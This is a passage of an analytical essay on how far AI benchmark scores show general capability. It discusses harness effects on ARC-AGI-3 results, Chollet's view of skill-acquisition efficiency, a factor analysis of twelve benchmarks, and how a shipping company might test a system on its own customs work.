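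Some of the agreement between benchmarks may come from the form of the questions. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring method, such as multiple choice or grading by another AI system, predicted similar rankings better than a shared named ability did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). A system that is good at producing the kind of answer a benchmark can score may be no better at handling a client who phones to complain.

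### A score belongs to a system and its set-up

A benchmark score also depends on the harness, the program that presents the tasks to a system, passes on its answers and controls what it can keep from one step to the next. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games are a striking example, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the harnesses behind them. With the Standard harness, the system carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra can spend more or less effort on reasoning, and ARC Prize tested several settings, including these:

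| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores with the two harnesses come from different effort settings, but the gap between the harnesses is almost as large when both use maximum effort. The harness mattered more than the effort setting, since Astra scored far higher in the Provider Adapter harness with no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

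OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier system, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness preserved the system's reasoning and condensed the history. The official harness had discarded the system's private reasoning after every move, so the system had to work out the game again each time. The official harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support this explanation.

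ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare systems from different developers under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a system can do with features its developer built for it. The shipping company should give more weight to the Provider Adapter score if it is buying a product that includes those features, and to the Standard score if it is building its own software around the bare system.

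Comparing scores across the two harnesses is a mistake, however. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol, but much smaller than the coverage suggested.

The two results also fit the cluster view fairly well. Astra had the same parameters in both harnesses. It could evidently reason well enough to solve nearly every game, but with the Standard harness it often failed because it couldn't retain what it had worked out. One weak ability can therefore keep strong ones from showing in a score, and averaging scores can hide a weak ability.

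### Skill and the ability to acquire it

An accurate score may still be poor evidence of general capability because of how the system achieved it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) distinguishes a system's skill at a task from its efficiency in acquiring new skills. He argues that developers can produce almost any level of skill by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge.

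He uses chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a woman who plays well must have learned by using a general ability that she could have used to learn something else. A chess program may owe its skill entirely to the people who wrote it. We can therefore infer general ability from the woman's skill but not from the program's.

Suppose two systems each win 90% of their games at a new card game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20,000. They are equally skilled at it, but the first learned far more efficiently and would be much more useful to someone who changed the game every week. Chollet's formal definition of intelligence also accounts for what a system knew beforehand and how much the new task differs from earlier ones. Learning in 20 practice games would be less impressive if the system had already trained on a hundred similar games.

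*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts this efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it. The doubt seems reasonable, since an old judge who is slow to learn new software may still be highly intelligent when she decides a case. Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want the system to do the task exactly as specified. The shipping company wants more than that because customs rules change.

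ARC-AGI-3 counts actions as a partial measure of how efficiently a player learns. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This result contradicted ARC Prize's prediction that action efficiency would continue to distinguish people from AI.

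This is good evidence that Astra learns unfamiliar games quickly, and it answers the complaint that such systems only repeat what they have practised. But the count starts only when a game begins, so it leaves out what Astra learned about games and puzzles in training, which may be a great deal. Chollet's definition would include that experience. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, and it points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the outside world.

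### Predicting one benchmark from the others

Researchers can test whether some abilities indicate others by hiding a score and trying to predict it, as Kearns did. Zhu used results that Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. The twelve benchmarks included four "economic" ones, designed to resemble paid work. One of these, GDPval, compares the quality of finished professional tasks, and another tests whether a system can carry out banking procedures correctly. Ninety-six configurations had scores on all twelve. A configuration is one system at one setting, so some systems appear more than once.

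Zhu first ran a parallel analysis of the scores, which retained a single factor. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, and the second was 0.91, below the 1.57 it had to exceed for a second factor to be retained. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. Removing each benchmark's trend over time lowered this to 59.6%. But the 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5.3 percentage points to a fall of 32.7, so it is unclear how much of the factor's dominance is due to release date. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

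Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The predictions were for configurations left out when the weights were calculated, which prevents a method from succeeding merely because it fits the data it has seen. The table gives the average results for the four economic benchmarks:

| What the prediction used | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and size | 46% |
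| Average score on the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other eleven benchmarks | 81% |
| First of the three factors alone | 11% |

Zhu's main comparison uses the plain average as its single index, not the first factor. The first factor dominates the battery, yet its figure is only 11%. The three factors are strongly correlated, and the weights in the predictive test reflect roughly the part of the first factor that the other two don't share, which likely explains the low figure. That part would leave out most of the general dimension, so the 11% is no reason to doubt that one overall score predicts well.

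Three factors predict slightly better than the average, reducing the typical error from 0.47 to 0.43 of a standard deviation. The advantage was clear for only three of the four economic benchmarks, and it depends on the prediction method. The figures of 77% and 81% come from a linear method, which adds up weighted scores. The average did better than the factors on all four benchmarks with two methods based on decision trees, which group systems by whether their scores pass certain thresholds. However, the tree methods were less accurate overall, and 96 configurations are few for such methods.

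A single index can miss useful information even when parallel analysis retains only one factor. A second factor must explain a lot of shared variance to be retained, but a much smaller pattern can improve a prediction. The three factors also improved predictions for most of the eight other benchmarks, so the information the average misses is not specific to economic tasks.

On the whole, Zhu's results are good support for the premise that tested abilities stand for others, at least among benchmarks like these. The average is also more than a stand-in for release date and size. Since those two explain 46% of the variance and the average explains 77%, the average should explain at least (77 − 46) / (100 − 46), or about 57%, of the differences that remain among systems of similar date and size. (This is a rough figure, because the two percentages come from different methods.)

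The customs manager has less information than Zhu had, though. Zhu could calculate how much weight to give each benchmark because other systems already had scores on the hidden one, but the manager has no scores on customs paperwork from any system. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, he could still use the other three for the prediction. Hiding all four would have been a harder test of whether academic results predict performance at work, and Zhu says he didn't run it. Zhu also predicted standardised scores, so his method would rank the four invented systems correctly on memory without showing that they all have almost none.

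### Eysenck's three meanings applied to AI

Eysenck's distinction between biological, test and real-life intelligence can be used to describe how an AI system's benchmark results relate to its work, for example in a customs office. The system's architecture and trained parameters would correspond to biological intelligence, its benchmark results to test intelligence, and its work after deployment to real-life intelligence. Like a person, a system can do well on tests and badly at work, because work also depends on its instructions, its access to the company's files and the staff who check its output.

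The analogy fails in several ways. Eysenck thought the brain largely determines how well a person learns. An AI system's architecture can do almost nothing before training, and training gives the system its abilities and knowledge at the same time, in the same parameters. The trained parameters are therefore more like the adult brain in Hebb's theory, which experience has already reorganised, than like Eysenck's biological intelligence.

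A person also uses the same brain for an exam and for a job, but an AI system can take the test in one harness and do the job in another. The results for Astra show how much difference this can make. The closest human parallel might be a patient with amnesia who has a diary only on some days.

Benchmarks can also affect the systems they measure, when developers change the next version of a system to raise its scores. This is similar to a school teaching to the test, except that developers can change a system more than a school can change its pupils. If developers concentrate on a benchmark, scores on it may rise without any improvement at work, and the relation between scores and performance at work in older systems may no longer hold for new ones.

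### From the benchmark to the job

Even for people, decades of studies have not settled how well test scores predict job performance. A sound estimate for AI would need dozens of systems doing the same job, rated by people who didn't know which system did which work.

Benchmarks that imitate work are a partial substitute. Zhu's best prediction of GDPval scores explained 88% of the variance, so a system's results on other benchmarks are an excellent guide to how well it does on professional tasks in a test. Zhu also describes a study in which Wan and colleagues built benchmarks around particular occupations and compared them with general ones across ten systems. In most comparisons, the occupational benchmarks predicted GDPval scores at least as well as the general ones. But GDPval is also a benchmark, and its tasks are well defined, while a customs clerk often has to find out first what has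 gone wrong.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a test closer to real work. They gave AI agents, systems that can carry out long series of actions on their own, the central research questions of two high-quality unpublished papers. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents should not have been able to learn the answers in training. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and each paper's authors graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

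Anyone who inferred from these agents' programming scores that they could do research would have been wrong. It is less clear what the failure shows about general capability. On the cluster view, the agents could write and run programs but lacked other abilities, perhaps the judgement to choose a promising idea. A defender of a single capacity could reply that open-ended research is harder than engineering, and that the agents didn't yet have enough of the capacity both require. Testing many systems would help decide between these explanations. If the systems that improve most at engineering also improve most at research, difficulty is the better explanation.

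Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. An author who has spent months on one answer may undervalue a different one. The study dates from July 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so it is weak evidence about what later systems can do.

Higher scores don't guarantee that users will find a new system more helpful, either. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on Artificial Analysis' index, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, judged it more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and he kept working mostly with Claude Opus 5.5. This is one person's impression, and other people use these systems for other things, but it shows that an experienced user can prefer a system for qualities that an index doesn't measure.

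The shipping company can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing the system on its own work. Suppose the system correctly handles 47 of 50 customs declarations chosen at random from last month's. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is then about 84% to 98%. The company doesn't need to assume that a mathematics benchmark measures reasoning, or that reasoning ability predicts performance on customs work. But it should test with the same harness it plans to use afterwards, and include some clients who come back weeks later, because a one-afternoon trial can't test whether the system remembers them.
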